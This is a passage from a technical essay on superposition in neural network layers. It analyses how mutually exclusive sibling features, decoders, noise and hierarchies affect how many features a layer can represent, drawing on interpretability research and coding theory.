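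Adding dimensions reduces the squared length that twelve siblings need. In a plane, adjacent siblings are 30 degrees apart and need a squared length of 7.5. In three dimensions, they can sit at the corners of an icosahedron, where adjacent siblings are about 63 degrees apart and need a squared length of 1.8. In six dimensions, they form six antipodal pairs with a squared length of 1, and the decoder can then recover graded values too.

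### Graded values in three dimensions

The limit of 2m for graded values assumes a tied decoder. An untied decoder reads sibling j along a direction vⱼ that can be set independently of wⱼ. For a reading to be correct at every strength, the bias must still be zero, vⱼ·wⱼ must be 1, and vⱼ·wᵢ must be zero or negative for every other sibling i.

In a plane, this extra freedom doesn't help. With no bias, the line that separates sibling j from the others has to pass through the origin, so all the others must lie in one half of the plane. The angles between j and its two neighbours must therefore add up to at least 180 degrees. Over all n siblings, these angles total at least 180n degrees. This total counts every gap around the circle twice, so it equals 720 degrees, and n can be at most 4.

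With a third dimension, there is no longer a limit. Let θᵢ = 2πi/n and c = cos(2π/n), and choose

wᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1)

vⱼ = (cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ, −c)/(1 − c)

When sibling i is active at strength x, the activation vector is x wᵢ and the reading of sibling j is

vⱼ·(x wᵢ) = x (cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − c)/(1 − c)

For j = i, this equals x. For any other sibling, cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) is at most c, so the reading is zero or negative and the ReLU outputs zero. So the decoder recovers every strength exactly, for any number of siblings.

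The third coordinate of the activation vector is x, whichever sibling is active, so it shows that some sibling is active and how strongly. For the dog breeds, it would be the strength of "dog". The decoder subtracts c times this coordinate, which gives it a threshold proportional to the strength of the active sibling. A bias cannot do this because it is the same on every input. A tied decoder cannot do it either, because it has to reuse wⱼ, whose third coordinate is positive, and so it adds a multiple of x instead of subtracting one. In three dimensions, a tied ReLU decoder can therefore read at most six graded siblings, while an untied one can read any number.

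The drawback is that the decoder's weights become large. With 100 siblings, each vⱼ has a length of about 716, while the feature directions all have length √2. An error of 0.001 in the activation vector along vⱼ would change the reading by about 0.7.

### Networks that memorise their training examples

The clearest examples of large polygons in trained networks come from an experiment on memorisation. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on a fixed set of T examples instead of an endless supply of new ones. They wanted to understand how a language model can reproduce text word for word. Using a separate neuron for each memorised passage would be wasteful, but only one passage is active at a time, so the model could store them in superposition.

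Each of their examples had 10,000 features. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten were active per example. The researchers then rescaled every example to length 1. The hidden layer had two dimensions, and training ran for 50,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

Such a training set is a sibling group. Every input is exactly one of the T examples, always at the same strength, so each example behaves like a binary feature. Two examples share on average 0.01 active features, so they are nearly perpendicular as inputs.

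When the number of training examples, T, was small, the directions of the 10,000 features had no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. Each example had a fractional dimension of 2/T. With many training examples, the network placed five features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The polygons of examples began to break down at about T = 700, and the pentagon of features appeared at about T = 5,000. Between these two values, the error on new data rose and then fell.

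Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but in his version the transition began at about 100 examples and ended at about 20,000. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. He then tried a training set of 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The network stored the repeated example alongside four ordinary features, in place of the pentagon's fifth feature.

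Henighan and colleagues note that, with infinite precision, polygons can store any number of perpendicular examples of equal length. If no two examples share an active feature, the formula for binary siblings applies, and the hidden vectors must grow in length roughly in proportion to the number of examples, T. But in the experiment, these lengths peaked at around T = 30. This suggests that networks trained on several hundred examples still spread them evenly around the circle but did not reconstruct them exactly.

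Binary values may not be the only reason these polygons are so large. Gurnee and colleagues contrasted them with results from Elhage and colleagues, whose networks tended to put no more than five graded features in a plane, but warned that the comparison is confounded because memorised examples are mutually exclusive as well as binary.

With this decoder, a large polygon works only for features that are both binary and exclusive. If the features are graded, exclusivity only raises the number that a tied ReLU can recover exactly in a plane from two to four. Large polygons also fail for binary features that aren't exclusive. Suppose 100 such features lie on a circle, and two that are two places apart are active together. The decoder should output 0 for the feature between them, but it outputs about 506.

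### Choosing the largest reading

So far the decoder has had to read every inactive sibling as zero. If it only has to identify the active one, it can choose the sibling with the largest reading. When all directions have length 1, the reading for the active sibling is its value x, and the reading for any other sibling is x times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is smaller. This works for any number of graded siblings in a plane, without a bias or a third coordinate.

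For binary values, even one dimension is enough if each sibling has its own bias. Suppose sibling j sits at position tⱼ on a line and has the score tⱼh − tⱼ²/2, where h is the activation. The sibling nearest to h then has the highest score.

Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, trained a network with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, while every other feature was present with a fixed probability at a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. To test the network, they activated each feature alone and checked whether its output was the largest.

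When the other features were each present with probability 0.95, the network got 31 of the 100 features right. When no other feature was ever present, making the features mutually exclusive, it could fairly easily get more than 50 right. In the comments, the post's author wrote that arbitrarily many features should be possible in this case and that he had found no clear limit.

The loss function largely explains this result. If only the target is active and only its error counts, any direction of length 1 with zero bias gives zero loss, wherever the other directions lie. The gradient changes only a direction's length, so plain gradient descent leaves the features at their starting angles. Random angles are almost certainly all different, so the active feature has the largest output once the lengths are close enough to equal. Failures occur when two directions lie close together and one is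 slightly longer.

Other commenters objected that the network never had to keep inactive features at zero. One of them had tried similar losses at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found that ignoring inactive features made the task unrealistically easy. The post's author agreed that the experiment depends on selecting the target. The result is still relevant to any network that chooses the largest of several outputs, but it doesn't show that a later layer could read the features separately.

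### Rounding, weight decay and noise

Rounding is the first limit on how many siblings fit on a polygon. Many networks use bfloat16, which keeps about eight binary digits and so can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. With 100 siblings on a circle, the active sibling's reading should be 506.8 − 505.8 = 1, but both numbers round to 506 and the reading becomes 0. The ordinary 32-bit format avoids this problem until there are more than 10,000 siblings in the plane.

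Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, penalizes long directions. The squared lengths of the directions on a circle add up to nR, which is about 90 for 12 siblings and 51,000 for 100. This total grows with the cube of n, while each sibling is active on a smaller share of inputs and so contributes less to the loss. Adding dimensions reduces this total, which for 12 siblings falls to 22 in three dimensions and 12 in six.

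Jermyn tested the networks of Henighan and colleagues and found that when they stopped memorising examples and started to learn features depended on how often each feature occurred. Networks with two hidden dimensions began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times, across very different levels of sparsity. Stronger weight decay should have made the change happen at smaller training sets if weight decay determined the timing, but the change happened at the same training set size.

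Noise reduces capacity more when the decoder compares each reading with a threshold than when it chooses the largest reading. Suppose the directions have length L, each coordinate of the activation vector has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the decoder may be wrong on at most 1% of inputs. At L = 100σ, a plane holds about 120 binary siblings if the decoder chooses the largest reading, but only 18 if it uses a threshold. This is because a threshold decoder's accuracy depends on the margin, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n², while choosing the largest reading depends on the distance between neighbouring points on the circle, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

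In higher dimensions, a large group can be decoded despite much more noise. At L = 11σ, a plane holds only 13 siblings even if the decoder chooses the largest reading, but 24 dimensions hold all 196,560 siblings of the kissing arrangement. Any two of them are at least L apart, so the chance that noise moves the activation vector closer to a particular wrong sibling than to the correct one is at most about 1 in 50 million. Each sibling has 4,600 neighbours at distance L, and the rest are far enough away to add almost nothing, so the total risk is about 0.01%. The calculation treats the errors as random and independent of the siblings. In a layer that represents several groups at once, the active features of the other groups also disturb the reading, and those errors depend on how the network arranges the groups.

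## How much capacity exclusivity adds when many sibling groups are active

When several groups are active at once, they interfere with one another. Exclusivity cannot prevent this, because features from different groups do occur together.

To isolate the effect of exclusivity, we can compare two collections of d = Gn features. In both, every feature equals 1 with probability p = q/n and 0 otherwise. In the first collection, the features form G independent groups of n siblings, with at most one sibling active in each group. In the second, all the features are independent. Both collections have k = Gq active features on average, so any difference in the width they need comes from exclusivity.

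Two examples show how the added capacity depends on the groups. Both have 100,000 features, of which 100 are active. In the always-active example, there are 100 groups of 1,000 siblings, and every group has an active sibling on every input, as a group of features for the previous token's identity would. In the rarely active example, there are 1,000 groups of 100 siblings, and each group is active on a tenth of inputs.

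### Linear readouts

A linear decoder predicts each feature from a weighted sum of the layer's m numbers plus a constant. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the decoder's average squared error that depends on the features only through their covariance matrix, the table of their variances and covariances. Exclusivity can therefore help a linear decoder only by changing this matrix.

Since two exclusive features have covariance −p², and p = q/n, the covariance matrix of a group is

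(q/n) I − (q/n)² J

where I is the identity matrix and J is an n-by-n table of ones. Multiplying J by a vector whose entries add up to zero gives zero, so every such vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue q/n. There are n − 1 independent vectors of this kind. The remaining eigenvector has equal entries, and its eigenvalue is q/n − n(q/n)² = q(1−q)/n. For n independent features, all n eigenvalues equal (q/n)(1 − q/n).

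Exclusivity saves a linear decoder at most one dimension per sibling group. Each eigenvalue of the siblings' covariance matrix is the variance of their values along one direction. The direction with equal entries corresponds to the number of active siblings. If exactly one sibling is active on every input, that number is always 1, so the eigenvalue is zero and the decoder can supply this component as a constant. The decoder can then recover n siblings from n − 1 dimensions, with the siblings represented as the vertices of a simplex.

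When the layer has fewer dimensions than this, the best linear scheme keeps only the m directions of greatest variance. Adding up the eigenvalues shows that it captures m/d of the variance for independent features and m/(d − k) for exclusive ones, provided that m is at most d − G. Exclusivity therefore helps a linear decoder as much as removing k features from the list would. With 1,000 dimensions, the share rises from 1.000% to 1.001% in both examples.

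Exclusivity adds a lot of capacity only when the groups are small and usually active. If every group is always active and the layer has one dimension per group, the share rises from 1/2 to 1 for groups of two, but only from 1/100 to 1/99 for groups of 100.

### Counting the possible inputs

Exclusivity reduces the number of sets of active features that a layer must tell apart. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits needed to identify one set.

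In the always-active example, 1,000¹⁰⁰ sets are possible, so identifying one takes 100 log₂ 1,000 ≈ 997 bits. Identifying an arbitrary set of 100 features out of 100,000 takes 1,136 bits, so exclusivity saves about 12%. In the rarely active example, identifying the 100 active groups takes 464 bits and identifying the active sibling in each takes 664, or 1,129 in total. Exclusivity saves about 7 bits here, less than 1%.

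In the informal note *Random Superposition*, Edmonds (2024) uses this kind of count to set a lower bound on the width of a layer whose dimensions hold one bit each. Such a layer needs at least 997 dimensions for the always-active groups, compared with 1,136 for the independent features. If each dimension holds more bits, both numbers shrink by the same factor, so the percentage saved stays the same.

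The saving is small because any two sparse siblings would seldom be active together even if they were independent. A random set of 100 features contains 4,950 pairs. In the rarely active example, about one pair in 1,000 consists of siblings, so a random set contains about five sibling pairs, and only about 0.6% of sets contain none. Exclusivity rules out the other 99.4%, but this saves only about log₂(1/0.006) ≈ 7 bits, because the number of bits needed to specify a set grows with the logarithm of the number of possible sets.

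The always-active groups gain more because a random set contains about 50 sibling pairs, and the chance of drawing exactly one feature from each group is about 10⁻⁴². Even so, the saving has a ceiling. When there are many large groups, it comes to

1.44 × [1 + ((1−q)/q) ln(1−q)]

bits per active group. This is about 0.72q for small q and rises to 1.44 when every group is always active. The cost of identifying the active sibling is log₂ n bits, which has no such ceiling. For many always-active groups, exclusivity therefore saves 50% of the bits in groups of two, 29% in groups of ten, 18% in groups of 100 and 13% in groups of 1,000.

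Counts of this kind give lower limits on width, which can be far below what a practical decoder needs. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that T threshold units reading an m-dimensional vector can produce at most (eT)^m distinct output combinations. With one unit for each of the 100,000 features, the independent features need at least 63 dimensions and the always-active groups need at least 56.

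If the layer can store numbers of unlimited precision, exclusivity need not save any dimensions at all. Number the features from 1 to d and let S be the set of active ones. Li and colleagues form the polynomial

p(y) = ∏_{l∈S} (y − l)²

and store its 2k coefficients, leaving out the first, which is always 1. The polynomial is zero at the number of an active feature and at least 1 at the number of an inactive one. Its value at any fixed y is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so a single threshold unit can check each feature. This takes 200 dimensions for any 100 active features, although some coefficients can have about 1,000 digits. A hundred always-active groups also fit in 200 dimensions if each has its own circle, and that arrangement has tiny margins too.

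### Thresholds and the strongest sibling

At ordinary precision, interference matters more than the number of possible sets. Suppose the layer uses random directions, whose m coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/m. Each direction then has a length close to 1, and the overlap between two of them has mean zero and variance 1/m. With k active features, the interference in each reading adds up to cross-talk with a variance of about k/m. Random directions don't depend on the groups, so this variance is the same whether or not siblings exclude each other.

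An active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, so a natural decoder uses a threshold at 1/2. An inactive feature then looks active if its cross-talk exceeds 1/2. The probability of this is roughly

exp(−(1/2)² / (2k/m)) = exp(−m/8k)

and there are nearly d inactive features, so errors become rare once m exceeds about 8k ln d. In both examples, that is about 9,200 dimensions.

Li and colleagues prove that this width is a sharp limit for random directions and a random set of k active features. As k and d/k grow, the probability that a decoder gets every feature right approaches 1 slightly above this width and 0 slightly below it. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives an upper bound of the same form, 8k ln(2d/δ), where δ is the failure probability and the tolerance is 1/2. This bound holds for any fixed set of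 active features, so it applies to exclusive groups. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, failure rates approached a Gaussian estimate as failures became rarer, which supports treating the cross-talk as Gaussian noise.

A threshold at 1/2 is not the best choice, because there are far more inactive features that could read too high than active ones that could read too low. Li and colleagues show that the best common threshold reduces the required width to

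2k (√(ln k) + √(ln(d−k)))²

With 100 of 100,000 features active, this is about 6,100 dimensions, and the best threshold is about 0.61. This improvement does not need exclusivity.

Exclusivity makes another decoder possible, which chooses the strongest sibling in each active group. An error occurs when an inactive sibling's cross-talk exceeds the active sibling's reading. The difference between the two readings has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2k/m, because each reading contributes its own noise. Compared with a threshold at 1/2, the variance has doubled but so has the margin, and the required width depends on the variance divided by the square of the margin. The error probability for each inactive sibling is roughly

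exp(−1² / (2 · 2k/m)) = exp(−m/4k)

The k active groups contain k(n−1) inactive siblings, so the required width is about 4k ln(k(n−1)). When every group is active, this is almost exactly 4k ln d, half the width required with a threshold at 1/2. In the always-active example, the required width is 4,600 dimensions. Compared with the best threshold, exclusivity reduces the width by a factor of only 1.3.

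The estimate adds the error probabilities as if each comparison had its own independent noise, although all the comparisons in a group share the same active reading. A formula by Li and colleagues for the largest of many sums that share a term corrects for this, but here it lowers the width by only about 1%. The formula also implies that, when every group is always active, the advantage over the best threshold approaches a factor of 1 with a few very large groups and 2 with many small ones. However, many small active groups also increase k, so the required width may exceed the number of features.

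The comparison assumes that all active features have the same strength, that the directions are random and that cross-talk is the only noise. The formulas are also approximations for very large k and d. With 100 of 100,000 features active, a direct calculation with normally distributed noise gives smaller widths than the formulas, but similar ratios between them. Reading half of all inputs without any mistake then takes roughly 7,500 dimensions with the threshold at 1/2, 5,000 with the best threshold and 3,500 when choosing the strongest sibling.

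Choosing the strongest sibling also requires knowing which groups are active. This requires no extra dimensions if every group is always active. In the rarely active example, a decoder given a list of the active groups would need only about 3,700 dimensions. Without the list, it has to keep the strongest reading in each of the 900 inactive groups below a threshold. These groups contain 90,000 features, nearly as many as the 99,900 that are inactive in the independent collection. The formula for the best threshold gives 6,100 dimensions for the exclusive groups and 6,140 for the independent features, so exclusivity gives almost no advantage without the list.

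So far, the number of active features has been fixed at 100. If features are independent, it varies from input to input, with variance Gq(1 − q/n). Exclusivity reduces the variance to Gq(1 − q). The standard deviation falls from 10 to 0 in the always-active example, but only from 10 to 9.5 in the rarely active one. Inputs with more active features have more cross-talk and cause a disproportionate share of the errors. If a layer is 20% wider than the limit for a threshold at 1/2, the variation in an independent collection nearly doubles the expected number of errors. The independent collection needs about 5% more width to offset this increase, which always-active groups avoid.

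### Separate dimensions for each group

Random directions don't take full advantage of exclusivity, because they spread the overlap evenly over all pairs of features. Shi and colleagues recount the standard result that the squared overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least d(d−m)/m. A layer can reach this minimum by spreading all d directions evenly, or by giving each of the G groups its own m/G dimensions, perpendicular to those of the other groups, and spreading the siblings evenly within them. In the second arrangement, all the overlap is between siblings, which are never active together.

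With 2,400 dimensions in the always-active example, a layer that spreads all its directions evenly exposes an inactive feature to interference from about 100 active features, each with a mean squared overlap of about 1/2,400. If each group instead has its own 24 dimensions, the inactive feature gets interference only from its one active sibling, with a mean squared overlap of about 1/24. The average squared interference is about 1/24 in both cases, which fits the finding that exclusivity barely helps a linear decoder.

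For a threshold decoder, however, one large overlap is much easier to handle than a sum of many small ones. The sum changes from input to input and occasionally crosses the threshold. A single overlap depends only on how the layer arranges two siblings, so the layer can keep it below the threshold on every input. As the kissing numbers show, 24 dimensions have more than enough room for 1,000 siblings at least 60 degrees apart. No overlap between siblings then exceeds 1/2, so a decoder with a threshold of 3/4 never makes a mistake.

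The table compares the approximate widths for both examples, using the formulas for large k and d where the directions are random.

| Arrangement and decoder | 100 groups of 1,000, all active | 1,000 groups of 100, 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, threshold at 1/2 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Random directions, best threshold | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| Random directions, strongest sibling, active groups known | 4,600 | 3,700 |
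| Separate dimensions, threshold at 3/4 | 2,400 | 8,000 |

The first two rows apply equally to independent features. The last row uses 24 dimensions per group in the always-active example and 8 per group in the rarely active one, since 8 dimensions can hold 240 siblings at least 60 degrees apart.

Giving each group its own dimensions works badly when groups are rarely active, because nine tenths of those dimensions are idle on any input. With 1,000 groups of 100 features, this approach needs less width than random directions with the best threshold only if each group is active on more than about 13% of inputs.

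The comparison in the always-active example probably overstates the benefit of exclusivity somewhat, because it gives the exclusive features a carefully designed arrangement and the independent ones random directions. The lower limit that Li and colleagues prove for threshold decoders applies to random directions, so a better arrangement for independent features may exist. They also leave open how reliable threshold decoders are with learned directions, so the widths in the table don't show what training would achieve.

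### Guarantees for every allowed input

The widths for random directions allow rare errors. A stricter requirement is that the decoder must work on every input with at most k active features, including the combinations that interfere most. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies this problem for a single linear map that must recover every feature to within an error ε.

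A width of order k² log d is enough to keep the error small when k of d features are active. If every overlap between feature directions is smaller than ε/k, the total error is at most ε, and random directions achieve this with about 4k² ln d/ε² dimensions. The width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k), even if the decoder has its own directions. For binary features, adding a bias and an activation function to the linear map does not help much.

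The required width grows with the square of k because interference from the worst combination of features adds up instead of partly cancelling. Cross-talk grows like √k for typical inputs, but like k when the overlaps of all k active features with the same reading have the same sign. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same contrast for the tied ReLU decoder with binary features. If the feature directions are spread evenly enough, the decoder can identify the active features on nearly all random inputs when their number is at most of order m/log d. If it must succeed on every input, the limit falls to order √(m/log d) for random directions and √m for the most evenly spread ones.

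Exclusivity limits the number of active features, k, to the number of groups, G. In the always-active example, k is always 100. Independent features have no such limit, and covering 99.9% of inputs requires allowing for about 132 active features. This raises k² by about 74% and the factor k in the width for sparse recovery by 32%. In the rarely active example, the limit of 1,000 helps little, since 99.9% of inputs have at most about 130 active features anyway.

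Exclusivity also undermines the argument for the quadratic lower bound. Garg and colleagues show that in a layer that is too narrow, at least one reading has a large overlap with 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces too large an error. But if those features are siblings, no such input exists because they can't be active together.

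With random directions, the number of dimensions needed still grows quadratically with the number of groups, G, even when siblings exclude each other. An unfavourable input can contain the sibling from each group that overlaps most with a given reading. Each of these overlaps is about √(2 ln(n)/m), so the total error is about G√(2 ln(n)/m), and keeping it below ε takes about 2G² ln(n)/ε² dimensions. If all groups are active, then G = k and n = d/k, and the k largest overlaps among independent features add up to the same total error.

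Giving each group its own dimensions removes the quadratic growth because siblings from different groups don't interfere. Overlaps within a group need only be smaller than ε instead of ε/k, which random directions achieve with about 4 ln n/ε² dimensions per group. Each group can reuse the same arrangement in its own dimensions, so G groups need about 4G ln n/ε² in total. With ten always-active groups of 100,000 siblings each, about 1,840 dimensions are enough to guarantee a tolerance of 1/2. The construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 22,100 to guarantee the same tolerance for any ten of a million features.

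The total number of dimensions cannot fall much further with a linear decoder. Suppose the input can switch independently between two siblings in each of G groups. If the decoder's error is always below 1/4, the layer must represent the G choices along linearly independent directions, so it needs at least G dimensions.

With G sibling groups, k of them active at once, exclusivity can reduce the width required for a strict guarantee with a linear map from roughly k² to roughly G, ignoring logarithmic factors. If every group is always active, G equals k, so the required width falls by about a factor of k. If each group is active on only a fraction q of inputs, G is k/q, and giving each group its own dimensions stops helping once there are more than about k² groups.

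### Sparse recovery and sparse superposition codes

The decoders so far read each feature separately. Compressed sensing, a method for recovering a sparse list of numbers from few measurements, instead searches for a whole list with few active features that accounts for the activation vector. It can recover any k active features with a width of order k log(d/k), which grows in proportion to k even in the worst case. Elhage and colleagues treat the corresponding lower bound as an upper limit on superposition in their toy autoencoder, whose decoder is much less powerful.

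Li and colleagues cite a more exact figure for typical inputs with nonnegative values: without noise, minimising the sum of the absolute feature values recovers them from about 2k ln(d/k) random measurements. With k = 100 features active out of d = 100,000, this is about 1,380 dimensions, less than a quarter of the width needed for the best threshold. Vompa describes orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly finds the feature that stands out most and removes its contribution. Each correct step reduces the cross-talk for the remaining features.

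Exclusivity helps such decoders less because they already remove much of the interference. For always-active groups, k = G and d/k = n, so k log(d/k) equals G log n. The values in each group also add up to 1, which gives the decoder G linear equations in addition to the m from the activation vector. If each of these G equations were as useful as a random measurement, the width would fall by one dimension per group, as with a linear decoder, from 1,380 to 1,280 dimensions, or about 7%.

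Communication engineers use always-active groups on purpose. Li and colleagues base their formula for the readings on Andrew Barron and Antony Joseph's work on sparse superposition codes. These codes divide a large set of random directions into sections and encode a message by adding one direction from each section. Each section is a sibling group, and the receiver must identify its active member from a noisy sum. Joseph and Barron proved in 2014 that a fast decoder can make errors nearly exponentially rare at any rate below the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible.

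This capacity sets a minimum width when the activation vector contains noise from other sources. If the signal in each dimension has 15 times the power of normally distributed noise, a dimension can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. The always-active groups then need at least 499 dimensions, and an arbitrary choice of 100 features needs at least 568. A code that allowed any 100 of the 100,000 directions could encode 1,136 bits per message instead of 997. Dividing the directions into sections loses 139 bits but lets each section encode its own part of the message.

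## Parent concepts and the reuse of dimensions across a hierarchy

So far the sibling groups have had no parent, but a layer may have to represent "dog" as well as the breed. Adding the parent changes how sibling directions compare with one another. It also offers a second way to save dimensions, because dog breeds and car models can share them.

### Siblings that cluster and still point apart

Toy networks spread exclusive siblings out, but in trained language models the directions of related concepts tend to lie close together. Both can be true if each child's direction is the sum of a parent part u and an offset of its own:

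wᵢ = u + oᵢ

Suppose u has length a and is perpendicular to all the offsets. The n offsets have length s and form a simplex, so the dot product of any two is −s²/(n−1). The cosine similarity of two siblings, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is then

(a² − s²/(n−1)) / (a² + s²)

For ten siblings with equal parent and offset lengths, the cosine similarity between any two siblings' whole directions is (1 − 1/9)/2 ≈ 0.44. The similarity between their offsets alone is −1/9. The whole directions therefore cluster even though the offsets are spread as widely as possible.

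Siblings have positive similarity whenever the parent part's length a is greater than s/√(n−1), where s is the offset length and n is the number of siblings. For ten siblings, this threshold is s/3. When a equals the threshold, the siblings are perpendicular, so ten perpendicular directions can also be written as their average, which is the parent part, plus a simplex.

Sibling offsets that point away from each other are poor evidence that the siblings are mutually exclusive, because offsets from an average always sum to zero. For n siblings, the average dot product between different offsets is therefore −1/(n−1) times their average squared length, whatever the data. The shared parent part, which is the siblings' average direction, is more informative if it is longer than chance would produce or if it matches a direction found separately for the parent.

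The parent part that siblings share need not interfere with reading the children. If the decoder reads child i along oᵢ/s², the reading is 1 for the active child and −1/(n−1) for each of its siblings, and the parent part contributes nothing. The shared part can also help when features occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on the words in real texts and found that features arranged by co-occurrence formed clusters of related meaning, in which interference could strengthen the correct readings.

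### How a parent feature helps a tied decoder

With a tied ReLU decoder, m dimensions can hold at most 2m graded siblings if the layer represents nothing else. Storing the parent as a separate feature can raise this limit. Suppose "dog" is always active at the same strength x as the breed. Let e be a direction of length 1, perpendicular to offsets oᵢ that also have length 1, and choose

w_dog = 2e

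wᵢ = √1.75 oᵢ − 1.5e

When breed i is active, the activation vector is the sum of both features:

h = x(w_dog + wᵢ) = x(0.5e + √1.75 oᵢ)

The reading of "dog" is 2 × 0.5x = x, and the reading of breed j is

wⱼ·h = x(1.75 oᵢ·oⱼ − 0.75)

For j = i this equals x. For any other breed it is zero or negative if oᵢ·oⱼ is at most 3/7, that is, if the offsets are at least 65 degrees apart. The number of offsets that can be this far apart grows exponentially with the dimension. In 100 dimensions, the counting argument used earlier for 60 degrees gives more than 20,000 graded breeds, compared with at most 200 without the parent.

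This construction works because the parent's activity provides a threshold proportional to the breed's strength, as the extra coordinate did for the untied decoder. Each breed's direction has a negative component along the parent's direction, although every activation vector for a dog has a positive one. The construction fails if the strengths of "dog" and the breed vary independently, and it doesn't show that training would find this arrangement.

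### Sharing child dimensions between branches

The simplest layout for a hierarchy gives every branch its own dimensions. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) uses coordinates of this kind for CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 larger classes of five. There are 19 coordinates for contrasts between the larger classes and 80 for contrasts within them, or 99 in total. N leaves need N − 1 contrasts however the tree divides them, so this layout uses only one dimension fewer than giving each leaf its own.

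If whole branches exclude each other, all of them can use the same child dimensions. Take 30 parents with 30 children each. Give each parent one dimension, number the children in every branch from 1 to 30, and give each number one dimension. A dog of breed 3 sets the dimensions for "dog" and "3" to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. A car of model 3 sets "car" and "3". The decoder reads each leaf as

ReLU(parent + child − 1)

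which is 1 if both dimensions are active and 0 if only one or neither is. The layer thus represents 900 leaves in 60 dimensions, while the layout without reuse needs 899. A tree with four levels of ten branches has 10,000 leaves and fits in 40 dimensions. The decoder then adds the four relevant dimensions and subtracts 3.

Only one leaf is ever active, so the 900 leaves also form a single exclusive group, which could fit in far fewer than 60 dimensions. Each leaf's direction has squared length 2, and its dot product with a leaf that shares its parent or its number is 1, so the nearest leaves are 60 degrees apart. A 24-dimensional space can hold 196,560 directions at least that far apart. The 60-dimensional arrangement uses more dimensions, but it lets a later layer read "dog" from one dimension without having to detect each breed. In the tightest packing, the breeds of dog need not lie near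 one another, and a single threshold may not be able to pick them out.

The margin shrinks as the tree gets deeper. A leaf's closest competitors match it at every level but one, so the relative margin is one half with two levels and a quarter with four.

Siblings can also overlap within each level. Eight dimensions hold 240 directions at least 60 degrees apart, so a two-level tree with 240 children per parent fits in 16 dimensions and has 57,600 leaves. If the part from each level has length 1, the readout is 2 for the active leaf and at most 1.5 for every other leaf, the same relative margin as in the four-level tree.

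### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasts superposition with composition. In composition, several features are active at once and together describe an object, as "red" and "circle" describe a red circle. Reusing dimensions across a hierarchy can combine superposition and composition.

Olah illustrates the difference with coloured shapes and on-or-off neurons, using examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A local code has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A compositional code has one for each colour and one for each shape. A dense code assigns each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern of active neurons, so four neurons can represent 16 coloured shapes.

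Composition and superposition draw on the same limited set of patterns, so using more for one leaves fewer for the other. With m on-or-off neurons, there are 2^m patterns. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so only m features fit. If features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so about 2^m fit, although reading them requires a nonlinear decoder. With ten neurons, that is 10 features in the first case and about 1,024 in the second.

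By this classification, the code for 900 leaves in 60 dimensions is purely compositional. It has 60 non-overlapping features, two of which are active on each input. The version with 240 overlapping directions per level resembles Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code, in which colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes. Olah describes it as a mixture of both strategies.

It is less clear whether the shared code still has one direction per feature. One description gives the layer 900 features, one per leaf, each with its own direction. The activation vector is the sum of these directions scaled by the feature values, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. Another description of the same vectors uses 60 features, each with its own dimension. But "3" is then a strange feature, because it refers to a breed in one branch and a model in another. If the shared dimension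 recorded a property that both branches have, such as colour, it would be a feature in the ordinary sense.

The 900 leaf directions are also less independent than separate features would normally be. They satisfy

w(dog, 3) + w(car, 7) = w(dog, 7) + w(car, 3)

because both sides contain the same four parts. A linear decoder therefore cannot read a single leaf. If it read 1 for (dog, 3) and 0 for the other three, the readings would add up to 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The ReLU solves this problem for single leaves, but one threshold unit still cannot respond to both (dog, 3) and (car, 7) while ignoring (dog, 7) and (car, 3). Olah gives the corresponding example for shapes. A neuron that reads the local code can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles, which the other codes do not allow.

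### When two branches are active

The equation between leaf directions causes errors when a photograph contains both a dog and a car. A dog of breed 3 and a car of model 7 produce the same activation vector as a dog of breed 7 and a car of model 3, so the ReLU decoder marks all four leaves as present. If k branches are active and their children all have different numbers, the decoder marks k² leaves as present, and k! matchings of parents to children produce the same vector.

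Two children chosen at random have different numbers 29 times out of 30. If they share a number, the vector is unambiguous, but the decoder still wrongly reads both leaves as 2.

The ambiguity comes from the regular layout of the code, not from a lack of dimensions. If the 900 leaves had random directions in 60 dimensions, every pair of leaves would almost certainly have a different sum, so a decoder could identify the right pair by searching through all of them. Olah notes that the local code can represent any set, such as a red circle and a blue square.

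Another remedy is to share child dimensions only between branches that never occur together. If dogs and cars appear in the same pictures, they need different sets of child dimensions, but each can still share a set with other branches. Finding the smallest number of sets is a graph-colouring problem, in which branches that occur together must get different colours. With two sets, the 30 parents and their children need 90 dimensions. If every branch can occur with every other, each of the 30 needs its own set.

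The shared code therefore suits a hierarchy of token identities, whose branches are always mutually exclusive, but not a hierarchy of passage topics, since one passage can mention both dogs and cars.

### What toy models have tested

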